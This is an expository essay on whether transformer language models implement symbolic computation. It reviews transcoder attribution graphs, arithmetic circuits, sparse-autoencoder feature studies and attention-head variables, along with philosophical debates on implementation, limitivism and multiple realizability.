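If the vectors for the states have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, multiplying M by the vector for "Texas" gives the vector for "Austin". If an invented state is given a new vector perpendicular to all of these, multiplying M by that vector gives zero, because M has no entry for it. A copying operation, by contrast, returns any vector it receives, including one that is new to the network.

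Classical programs use both general rules and links between particular contents. For example, a program might use one general procedure to look up any capital in a database where each entry links one country to its capital. Content-specific links in a transformer are therefore evidence against a symbolic level only if they account for all of its computation.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

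An SAE describes states, so it does not show how one feature leads to another. In 2024, Samuel Marks and others introduced sparse feature circuits, an early method for tracing these connections. They estimated how much each SAE feature, and each reconstruction error, affected later features and the model's output. But the link between two SAE features at different layers combines everything the model computes in between, including the non-linear functions of its neurons.

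A transcoder replaces part of that computation. It receives the same input x as an MLP layer, and researchers train it to reproduce the MLP's output y from a few active features:

a = JumpReLU(Ex)

ŷ = Da

This makes a transcoder feature roughly like an if–then statement. If the input matches the feature's encoder vector for "Dallas", the feature adds its decoder vector for "Texas".

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens explanations. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version needed Copenhagen features only in the first layer. The shorter explanation can be misleading, however. The ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark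 features strengthening each other, and if the original model does this too, the cross-layer version leaves it out.

To explain one answer, the team builds an attribution graph in five steps:

1. They run the original model on a prompt and record its attention weights, the scaling factors it uses to normalize its vectors, and its MLP outputs.
2. They replace the MLPs with transcoder features and hold the attention weights and scaling factors at their recorded values.
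3. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, which makes up the difference exactly.
4. They calculate the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error node on later features and on the output.
5. They discard nodes and edges with little influence on the answer, and group features with similar roles by hand.

Because the attention weights and scaling factors are fixed, the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

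effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose "say Austin" is active when its inputs add up to more than 1.2. It receives 0.8 from "Texas", 0.5 from "say a capital" and 0.3 from an error node, for a total of 1.6. Without "Texas" the total would be 0.8, and without "say a capital" it would be 1.1, so the feature needs both. Without the error node the total would be 1.3, and the feature would still be active.

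### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could first identify the state, or it could rely on a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes:

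| Edge | What the link connects |
|---|---|
| "Dallas" to "Texas" | A city and its state |
| "capital" to "say a capital" | A word and a type of answer |
| "Texas" and "say a capital" to "say Austin" | A state and a type of answer, together, to one city |
| "Dallas" to "say Austin" | Two cities, without the state |

To test the graph, the team intervened on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features, which it had found by asking the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

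Every edge in the table connects particular contents. The third edge could still be an instance of a general operation that takes any state and returns its capital. The Sacramento result is equally compatible with such an operation and with a lookup table that has a separate entry for each state. Inserting places that were not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, which suggests that the step does not accept all contents equally, though the inserted features may just have been a poor match for the prompt.

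The way the steps fit together is more general than the steps themselves. The model used the state the same way whether it had derived the state from "Dallas" or the researchers had inserted it. Similarly, a program can pass the result of one function to another without recording how it obtained that result.

Attention also has to bring the information about Dallas to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer. The graph includes the information moved, but not why attention took it from that token. This omission is serious because finding a token by its relation to other tokens, whatever it stands for, would be a non-content-specific operation. Another graph traces how an 18-layer model completed the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". The word "National" had little influence on the answer in this graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect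 that it mainly affected which tokens the model attended to.

### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good test because people have a general procedure for it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its features form several paths. In one, a "lookup table" feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with varying precision, and one of their features is active for sums near 92. Together, the paths give 95.

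This method does not need to carry a 1 from one column to the next. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the model has narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, and has computed that the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs something like a lookup table. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly has a value of the form g(x) + h(y), with a separate contribution from each number. The following totals are therefore always equal:

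[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

The feature's values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature is also active for a sum that isn't 5. No single feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model needs intermediate features for particular combinations.

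Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, as expected if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The last-digit path therefore has a separate effect, but the researchers could not predict the answers exactly.

The link from 6 and 9 to 5 is content-specific, but a schoolchild also memorizes single-digit sums and still has a general procedure, because the rule for carrying works in any column. Haiku's division of the problem into size and last digit also works for many pairs of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues still describe the features as several heuristics rather than "a coherent procedural program", because almost none of the features represents the full answer until the last layers.

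A different description makes the same computation look more like a rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence in the geometry of number representations of a method that works like adding angles on a clock. Suppose the digit d lies at an angle of 36° × d. Then 6 and 9 are at 216° and 324°, which add up to 540°, or one and a half turns. That points to 5, the last digit of 15. This one operation covers all hundred pairs of digits, whereas the dictionary has separate features for different combinations. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. But the clock method works only because the digits have the right arrangement, so it applies to numbers in general but not to every kind of content.

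Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, contrast a collection of memorized facts with a circuit that connects them. They discuss grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples for a long time and then abruptly begins to solve new ones. Measures of the network's internal complexity often fall at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced many separate links with a simpler procedure. Training can therefore produce general operations, but Haiku's mixture of lookup tables and estimates shows that a model may perform well without fully making this transition.

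### Connections that hold across prompts

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, whereas a rule applies to many prompts. Part of the connection between two transcoder features, called the virtual weight, is the same on every prompt. It is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors that feed into the later feature.

Virtual weights are often hard to interpret on their own. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest weights for a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to apparently unrelated features. Millions of features share the residual stream, so there are weights even between features that are never active together on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they accounted for how often features were active together, many more of the connections made sense, but some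 extremely small weights then appeared important. For addition, they could avoid much of the interference by considering only features that were active on addition problems.

A law that ignores interference is accurate only while the interfering features stay inactive. Unusual text could activate an unusual combination of features and make the ignored weights matter. This is the kind of failure Smolensky predicted for conceptual-level rules.

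### How faithful the graphs are

The most demanding test runs the whole model with transcoder features in place of its MLPs, without freezing attention or correcting errors. For the 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To exclude easy prompts, the test used only those on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

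Small errors in each layer can produce such a low figure because they accumulate. If each of the model's 17 MLP layers had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer, the replacement would agree with the original on 0.96¹⁷ of prompts, or about 50%. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows how fairly accurate descriptions of each layer can combine into an inaccurate description of the whole model.

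Once the researchers add error nodes and fix the attention weights, the replacement model reproduces the original output exactly. This would be true of any transcoder, however bad, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. Nothing in the graph explains the error nodes. In one example, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the input tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, only 37% traced back to the tokens.

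The replacement model can also match the original's outputs through different mechanisms, so the team compared the graphs with interventions on the original. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The team separately made the same change in the original model and in the replacement model with error nodes. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers.

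Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. These results fall far short of the complete and precise description that would refute Smolensky. They do not confirm his view either, since the failures may have occurred because of the transcoders or because the graphs do not explain attention.

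In 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and others began to fill that gap by adding the contributions of feature pairs to attention scores, so that an attribution graph can include reasons why attention moved information. Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have also jointly replicated and extended attribution graphs and published the results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

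### Whether the effects of features add up

Simple laws over features would be easier to find if the effect of several features were just the sum of their individual effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one token and removed different subsets of them, leaving everything else in the activation vector unchanged. They measured behaviours such as choosing a singular or plural verb, and fitted a formula with one number for each feature:

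predicted behaviour = c + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θ₁₆s₁₆

Here s is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The team fitted the formula on 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others. The formula typically left 1.5–8.2% of the variance unexplained across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

Some of the underlying operations may still depend on combinations of features despite such a small remainder, because an additive formula can approximate them well. For example, suppose that a neuron's activity is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. The best additive formula, −¼ + ½s₁ + ½s₂, still explains two thirds of the variance over the four possible cases. Adding terms for pairs of features improved the predictions in all 18 settings.

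The additive formula also fit better with the SAE's directions than with arbitrary ones in every setting. To make the comparison, the researchers rotated the 16 feature contributions among themselves, keeping their total and the space they covered unchanged. For verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the formula left 2.2% of the variance unexplained with the SAE's directions and 12.0% with the rotated ones. This is evidence that a dictionary can be more than an arbitrary change of coordinates, because the choice of coordinates affects how simple the laws are.

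But additive effects are poor evidence of classical rules. If each feature adds its own contribution to the answer, the arrangement of the features makes no difference, whereas the tape machine's output depends on the structure of the whole expression. The experiment may also have missed some structure-sensitive processing, since its main tests examined a single token at a fairly late layer. In Mistral 7B, the additive formula left about 27% of the variance unexplained for factual questions at layer 8, compared with 5.5% at layer 24. Part of this decline came from there being less computation left after the later layer, since random directions usually showed a similar decline.

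The formula did much worse when Ma and colleagues combined 16 steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. It left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding terms for pairs of directions reduced this to 39%. One possible reason is that steering adds directions to the model's state, whereas the main experiments only removed existing contributions. In those experiments, halving the size of the changes usually made their effects more additive.

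### Features for operations

A feature for a general operation should behave differently from a feature for a particular fact. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on programming to distinguish value-like features, which carry stable information such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies.

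Researchers looked for pointer-like features at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a random string of words and copy the word that had followed it. In another, it read that every "storpist" is a "stopin" and had to apply that rule to a new individual. They kept only prompts the model answered correctly. Since the words were invented, the model could not have relied on a stored link between them, so it must have been able to retrieve the connection from the prompt.

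The team selected features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. Removing these features always reduced accuracy more than removing control sets of similarly active features. In a task where sets of words determined a label, removing nine features of a TopK dictionary reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, compared with 94% when control sets were removed. Four of the five features for copying were among these nine, which suggests that the model reuses some features for different operations.

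Hoang and colleagues then removed each feature separately in many contexts and compared the effects on the model's output. Of 239 selections of pointer-like features across tasks and dictionaries, only six had effects along a single direction or in a small set of directions. Simple patterns were more common for value-like features from questions about cities and countries, but only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had effects along a single direction.

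A general copying operation should have scattered effects, because removing it would hurt the prediction of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. But a feature could also have scattered effects because it contributes to many unrelated computations, or because it indicates that an answer is due without helping to find it. A more decisive test would use the word the model was about to copy to predict the effect of removing the feature. If one formula made accurate predictions even for words that had not been used to fit it, the feature would be part of an operation with a variable.

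### Variables in attention heads

Better evidence of variables comes from attention heads. In "Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2025), Yukang Yang and others studied how models continue patterns such as ABA, in which the last item repeats the first. For example, after "dax wug dax" and "fep lom fep", the model should continue "blick tiv" with "blick". It cannot solve this by learning which words usually follow one another, because every example uses different words.

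Yang and others report that three groups of attention heads each do one part of the task. Heads in early layers represent a token by its place in the pattern, such as "A", based on its relations to other tokens. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict that the next item is an "A". Later heads retrieve the word that currently fills that place, "blick". They supported this account by intervening on the heads and removing them.

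These steps resemble the tape machine much more closely than the link from Texas to Austin does. The same prediction applies whatever words fill the pattern, and the retrieved word needs no stored connection to the others. However, the evidence concerns attention heads, not dictionary features. To state the process as a rule over features, researchers would have to find features for places such as "A" and show that the heads respond to them regardless of which word fills the place. The variables would also not be ordinary concepts such as "Texas", so a dictionary of concepts alone would leave them out.

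Lindsey and colleagues found a possible variable of a different kind when Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the next line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" affected the final word only when done at the line break. The line break seems to hold a planned word that researchers can replace. However, the team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. The connections from "rabbit" and "green" to the output could also still be separate links.

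### A transformer that runs a production system

A network can follow symbolic rules exactly if someone designs its weights to do so. In "Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks" (2024), Smolensky and others used production systems, a classical architecture whose programs consist of condition–action rules. When memory matches a rule's condition, the system carries out the action, which changes the memory and may allow another rule to apply.

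They designed a language for writing such programs and a compiler that translates them into the weights of a transformer. They proved that the language can express any computation a general-purpose computer can perform. Because the weights are compiled from a program, every step of the resulting network has a known symbolic interpretation. This shows that the transformer architecture can perform exact symbol processing, but it is not evidence that training produces the same mechanism.

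Unlike ordinary language models, the compiled network uses discrete attention. Ordinary attention spreads its weight over all available tokens in proportion to the exponential of their scores. Suppose the token matching a rule's condition scores 5 and every other token scores 0. With one other token, the matching token gets 99.3% of the weight. With 99 others, it gets only 60%, and the remaining 40% brings in information from tokens that do not match. Discrete attention would select the matching token in both cases. A trained transformer can approach this behaviour by learning larger differences between scores, but finite scores always leave some weight on the other tokens.

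## Whether a transformer with symbolic features merely implements a symbol system

Even if researchers found a transformer whose features had constituents and followed general rules, Fodor and Pylyshyn would not have counted this as a success for connectionism. Their 1988 argument, summarized in Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey, is a dilemma. Either neural networks fail to explain why thought is systematic and productive, which makes them poor models of the mind, or they explain it only by implementing a classical symbolic architecture. (Thought is productive if people can form an unlimited number of new thoughts.) Networks that implement a classical architecture describe only the hardware it runs on, much as a circuit diagram describes a computer but not its programs.

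The dilemma assumes that thought is systematic and that only a classical architecture could explain this. According to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, some critics responded by building specialized networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had expected, and others argued that people are less systematic than the two had assumed.

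Language models are clearly productive to some degree. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. The evidence about systematicity is less clear. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers on artificial tests recombine known words almost perfectly within familiar structures but fail almost completely when the structure is new, such as a chain of prepositional phrases longer than any in training. Wu and others argued in 2024 that quirks in one test's notation cause much of this failure. When they removed the quirks, transformers did much better.

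In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer to infer rules from a few examples, using many small, randomly generated languages. On new instructions it was as accurate as people and made similar mistakes. Critics then found that it failed on trivial variations and on more repetitions than it had seen in training. So it is still disputed whether networks can explain systematicity. If they can, it matters what implementing a classical architecture would involve.

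### What implementation requires

In a strict sense, a network implements a symbol system if each step of the symbolic computation corresponds to a step of the network. Let x be the network's state and F(x) its next state. Let h translate network states into symbolic expressions, and let G be the symbolic rule. The network implements the rule if:

h(F(x)) = G(h(x))

Letting the network take a step and then translating the result gives the same expression as translating first and then applying the rule. This equality has to hold for every state in the relevant domain, including states the network never happens to enter, because the tape machine would also write P for expressions that nobody has given it.

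The earlier network that adds b to a at each step shows how implementation differs from approximation. Suppose h keeps only a and the rule is that a stays the same. The network implements this rule if it includes the rounding step, because a small b then never changes a, but otherwise it only approximates the rule.

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, point out that cognitive scientists often use "implementation" loosely, saying for example that a network implements compositionality without first specifying every operation this involves. McGrath and Russin accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of switching between this loose sense and a strict one that requires the full specification. The loose sense makes it easy to classify a network as an implementation, but only the strict sense would justify ignoring the network, because a complete specification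 leaves nothing to learn from it. A network is therefore a "mere" implementation only if the symbolic theory is already complete and the network's departures from it explain nothing.

Features that passed all six tests would come close to strict implementation. The dictionary would be the translation h, the rules over features would be G, and exactness would ensure that nothing else affected the outcome. The rules would also have to ignore the features' precise strengths, because otherwise G would operate on quantities instead of discrete symbols. Even if they did, the features would not be a *mere* implementation, because researchers would have discovered the symbol system by studying the network.

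Behaviour alone cannot establish that a network implements a symbol system. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum defend the hypothesis that much of thinking uses a language of thought, a system of mental representations with a sentence-like structure, and list six core properties of such a language. In *Properties of LoTs*, McGrath, Russin and colleagues (2023) reply that properties of this kind could be either what makes something a language of thought or only signs of one. If they are what makes something a language of thought, a network that has them all has such a language and could be an implementation of it. If they are only signs, a different mechanism might also produce them, and the network could be an alternative to a language of thought.

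The ability to understand both "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" is only indirect evidence of a symbol system, because a large enough table of sentences could also produce it. Fodor and Pylyshyn define classical systems as having representations with constituents and operations that respond to their structure. Only evidence about a transformer's internal processing can show that it has these.

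### Eliminativism, implementationalism and limitivism

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views of how networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists, such as Rumelhart and McClelland, hold that cognitive science can do without symbols because networks succeed. McClelland and others wrote in 2010 that symbolic theories are "occasionally useful but often misleading". Implementationalists, such as Fodor, Pylyshyn and Gary Marcus, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. Limitivists, such as Smolensky, hold that networks approach symbol systems in a limit but realize them only approximately. McCoy and colleagues think the limitivist view is most likely correct.

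| View | Symbols in the network | Departures from symbolic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | At most a rough summary of what it does | Common, because the network does not compute with symbols |
| Implementationalism | The items it computes with | None, except for faults in the hardware |
| Limitivism | Central to how it organizes information, but imprecise | Smaller as the network approaches the limit |

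McCoy and colleagues do not specify which limit this is. It could involve more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision, less noise or sharper versions of gradual operations. Attention illustrates the last possibility. In the earlier example with 99 competing tokens, raising the matching token's score from 5 to 10 would increase its share of attention from 60% to 99.6%, and raising it to 15 would give 99.997%.

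### The evidence for limitivism

The case for limitivism depends on how well tensor product representations can replace the vectors of language models. When McCoy and colleagues used these representations to edit parts of GPT-OSS's input, the model gave the expected answer 90.3% of the time on average. The successes are evidence against eliminativism, since they show that the model's answers depended on the edited structure. McCoy and colleagues regard the failures as evidence against implementationalism, because a true symbol system would treat the edited symbols correctly every time.

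The failures are weaker evidence than they appear, because GPT-OSS also makes mistakes on unedited inputs. It solved 76% of the syllogisms, correctly converted 94% of sentences to the passive, and scored above 96% on each of the other four tasks. If the edits were spread evenly over the six tasks and the edited inputs were as hard as ordinary ones, perfect edits would succeed only 92–95% of the time. A wrong answer also does not show that a system lacks exact symbols, since a classical program with a faulty rule for syllogisms would get some syllogisms wrong too.

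The analysis method could account for the rest of the shortfall. Researchers choose the roles by hand and fit the filler and role vectors to a limited number of examples. If GPT-OSS had an exact symbolic code whose roles differed slightly from the chosen ones, the edits would still sometimes fail. The method can produce better results, since edits worked almost perfectly in small networks that manipulated lists of letters, but those networks were much easier to analyze because they had only 26 letters and 21 roles to represent.

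Another result is harder to attribute to the method. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer" from GPT-OSS's full-stop vectors. It reconstructed 71% of sentences word for word from the model's middle-layer vectors and 96% from tensor product versions of the same vectors, although it had been trained only on the originals.

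This large difference in whole-sentence scores corresponds to a small difference in word error rates. For twelve-word sentences with independent errors, an error rate of about 3% per word would produce a whole-sentence score of 71%, and a rate of about 0.3% would produce 96%.

The decoder did better with the tensor products than with the original vectors. It should have done worse if the tensor products were just poor copies. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the original vectors have a slightly distorted symbolic structure. The decoder learned to rely on this structure, and the tensor products supplied it without the distortion.

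There are at least two ways to explain the result without distorted symbols. One is that GPT-OSS's vectors contain an exact tensor product plus other information, such as the likely topic of the next sentence. The encoder receives only the words and their roles, so it omits much of this information. The extra information could interfere with the decoder even if the model stored every word at full strength, much as overlapping features can reduce each other's read-outs in superposition.

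The other explanation is that the encoder averages over many sentences. It calculates its vector from a sentence's words, not from GPT-OSS's vector for the sentence, so it can restore words that GPT-OSS has lost. Suppose GPT-OSS stores "polite" at full strength in 90% of the relevant vectors and omits it from the rest. An encoder trained to minimize squared error would learn to include "polite" at 0.9 of full strength every time. A decoder that recognizes any word above half strength would then find "polite" in 90% of the original vectors but in all of the tensor products. No original vector would contain an approximate symbol, since the word would be either fully present or absent.

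Researchers could test this by measuring how strongly each word is present in individual vectors. Strengths that varied gradually around the full value would favour limitivism. Two clusters, one at zero and one at full strength, would suggest a discrete code that occasionally loses a symbol.

The decoder was also a new network, and the same distortions may not affect GPT-OSS itself. The model's accuracy hardly changed when McCoy and colleagues replaced its own input vectors with tensor products. It got 24% of the syllogisms wrong, so removing the distortions could have improved its accuracy on them considerably. The departures from tensor products therefore seem to have done GPT-OSS little harm or good overall in these tasks.

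### Imperfect computers

A classicist can reply that every physical computer is approximate too, so if implementation required perfect hardware, no physical system would implement anything. The voltages in a chip always deviate slightly from their nominal values, and a fault occasionally changes a stored bit, but we still say that a laptop implements its word processor rather than approximates it.

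A computer's physical imperfections do not help to explain what its program does. Its circuits correct most deviations before they affect a result, and the remaining faults do not normally depend on what the symbols mean. A bit is no more likely to flip in a sentence about rain than in one about bridges. A neural network's departures from symbolic rules, by contrast, may follow a pattern that helps to explain its behaviour.

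McCoy and colleagues accept that these departures could be noise, but suspect that the departures let networks combine systematic processing with the fuzzier, statistical aspects of cognition. In their 2024 introduction to language models, Millière and Buckner similarly refer to research suggesting that networks may seem more resilient and capable than rule-based systems because they can generalize by blending vectors.

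*Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes an experiment in which the departures do explain something. It used a symbolic theory of syllable structure that permits some kinds of languages and rules out others. McCoy and others trained a network on many artificial languages of the permitted kinds, so that it learned which kinds of syllable patterns were likely. The network could then learn a new pattern from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but this took far more training.

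The symbolic theory explains why the network learned permitted languages so quickly, but not why it eventually learned the others. A program with the theory built in as a strict rule would never have learned them. The theory classifies these languages as impossible, but the network only needed more data to learn them. Treating this as a hardware fault would overlook how the network's learning differs from the theory.

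Similar departures occur in people. Griffiths and colleagues note that knowledge of the world interferes when people and language models judge whether an argument is valid. Networks trained on compositional tasks also matched the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models did.

Classicists can attribute such errors to something other than the symbol system. People struggle with sentences like "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", and linguists have attributed this to limited memory rather than limits in the grammar. Griffiths and colleagues point out that one could defend at least some network failures in the same way. But this defence only preserves the claim that part of the system is symbolic. If predicting the errors requires knowing the underlying vectors, symbols alone do not fully explain the behaviour.

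Even an exact implementation could have properties that the symbolic description leaves out. McCoy and colleagues mention that a network may get worse only gradually as noise increases, whereas a discrete program might stop working altogether. A network can also learn through many small changes to its weights, which a purely discrete program cannot do.

### Learned and built-in structure

The symbolic structure that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-OSS was almost certainly learned. Some transformers add a vector for each position to the residual stream, which would give them a ready-made set of roles. GPT-OSS instead uses positions only to adjust the queries and keys in attention, so the roles that the team edited in the residual stream must have developed during training.

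Whether a structure is symbolic does not depend on where it came from. If an automated search found the tape machine's program, it would be just as classical as if a person had written it. But the origin matters for explaining systematicity. A classical architecture guarantees systematicity, while a transformer has it only if training produced it. Fodor and Pylyshyn could therefore be right that a successful network implements a symbol system and still be wrong about what makes the network systematic.

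The distinction between learned and built-in structure is also less clear in transformers than in older networks. Griffiths and colleagues compare attention to looking up an address in a computer's memory, because information at one position can direct attention to another. A transformer therefore starts with a mechanism useful for symbolic processing, but must learn what to look up and what the results mean.

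A transformer also learns from data that symbol systems helped produce, including language, mathematics and computer code. Griffiths and colleagues think such data are critical for the abilities they describe. If so, language models show that a learner can acquire symbolic behaviour without built-in symbols, but not that it could do so without any symbols in its environment.

These results do not rule out innate symbols in people either. A person learning a language encounters roughly 10 to 100 million words, while developers train large language models on trillions. Models trained on a human amount of text have much weaker linguistic abilities. In McCoy's experiment with syllables, a bias toward the right kinds of structure reduced the number of examples the network needed by a factor of 200, which suggests one reason for the difference.

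### Multiple realizability

Something is multiply realizable if physically different systems can have it. Chess can be played with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so being made of wood can't be what makes something a pawn. Philosophers have used similar reasoning to argue that psychology is independent of neuroscience. If the same thought can occur in a brain or in silicon, the details of either might seem irrelevant to what the thought is.

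McGrath and Russin accept one conclusion that people have drawn from this argument, that mental states are not identical to any particular kind of physical state. They reject another, that researchers can study the mind without studying what realizes it. A chess player who already knows the rules can ignore what the pawns are made of, but someone who had to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row look the same. Physical details can be evidence about function even if other chess sets lack them.

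Nobody has a complete list of symbolic rules for continuing ordinary text, so if a transformer implemented such rules, its features and circuits would be the main evidence of what they were. This evidence could also change the symbolic theory, so, as McGrath and Russin put it, "not all implementation is 'mere'". It might show, for example, which kind of compositionality the model uses, or whether it needed built-in biases to acquire it.

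Multiple realizability also makes it harder for classicists to exclude tensor products on the grounds that they do not physically contain their parts. If only function matters, physical containment should be irrelevant, provided that the network can use and replace each part in every way a classical machine can. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still insist that a whole must physically contain its parts, but they would then need a reason to restrict how a symbol system can be realized.

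### Where symbols belong

Several recent authors seek a position between implementation and elimination, but they differ on where symbols belong. Griffiths and colleagues place them mainly at Marr's computational level, which describes the problem a system solves. Grammar and logic describe what a good solution looks like, while a network may approximate that solution without manipulating symbols. On this view, people's ability to combine ideas and learn quickly no longer shows that they think in symbols, because networks can do these things too. Griffiths and colleagues allow that networks may contain symbols, and say that interest in sparse autoencoders suggests representations that are, if not discrete, at least easier to reconcile with symbolic accounts.

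McCoy, an author of that paper, goes further in later work on tensor products. He and his colleagues argue there that approximate symbols are central to the algorithms and representations of networks, not just to the problems networks solve. The successful edits to GPT-OSS support this, at least for tasks well suited to symbols, because they changed the model's internal vectors and not just a description of its task.

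Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* that language models use symbolic processing, continuous processing and everything in between. She illustrates this with the sigmoid, a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Raising its input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.73, while raising the input from 5 to 6 raises the output only from 0.993 to 0.998. A network can therefore get graded or nearly on-or-off behaviour from the same function.

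She finds near-discrete processing mostly in grammar, where symbolic theories have been most successful. In one translation network, changing a single neuron turned a French verb from the past tense to the present. In GPT-2, researchers traced how several attention heads complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress that name, and a third group copies the remaining name, "Mary". When the researchers disabled the copying heads, backup heads partly took over, which a simple symbolic program would not do.

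Boleda calls processing near-discrete if a small part of the network helps cause the processing of one piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. She admits that this definition is fuzzy, and it requires neither discrete values nor a syntax. A graded dictionary feature for plural nouns could meet it, as could a single node labelled "A&B", Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of a representation without symbolic parts. Her examples are therefore good evidence that some processing is localized and interpretable, but only some of them resemble classical computation.

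Millière and Buckner leave open whether transformers merely implement a symbol system. They describe transformers that learned to track variables on an artificial task by using their vector space as a kind of addressable memory. They also cite evidence that language models connect entities with their attributes by adding matching "binding ID" vectors to both. These mechanisms can perform systematic operations, but philosophers still disagree about whether they amount to a classical architecture. They disagree partly about what standard to apply, since an idealized symbol system is guaranteed to handle every new combination correctly, while people are not.
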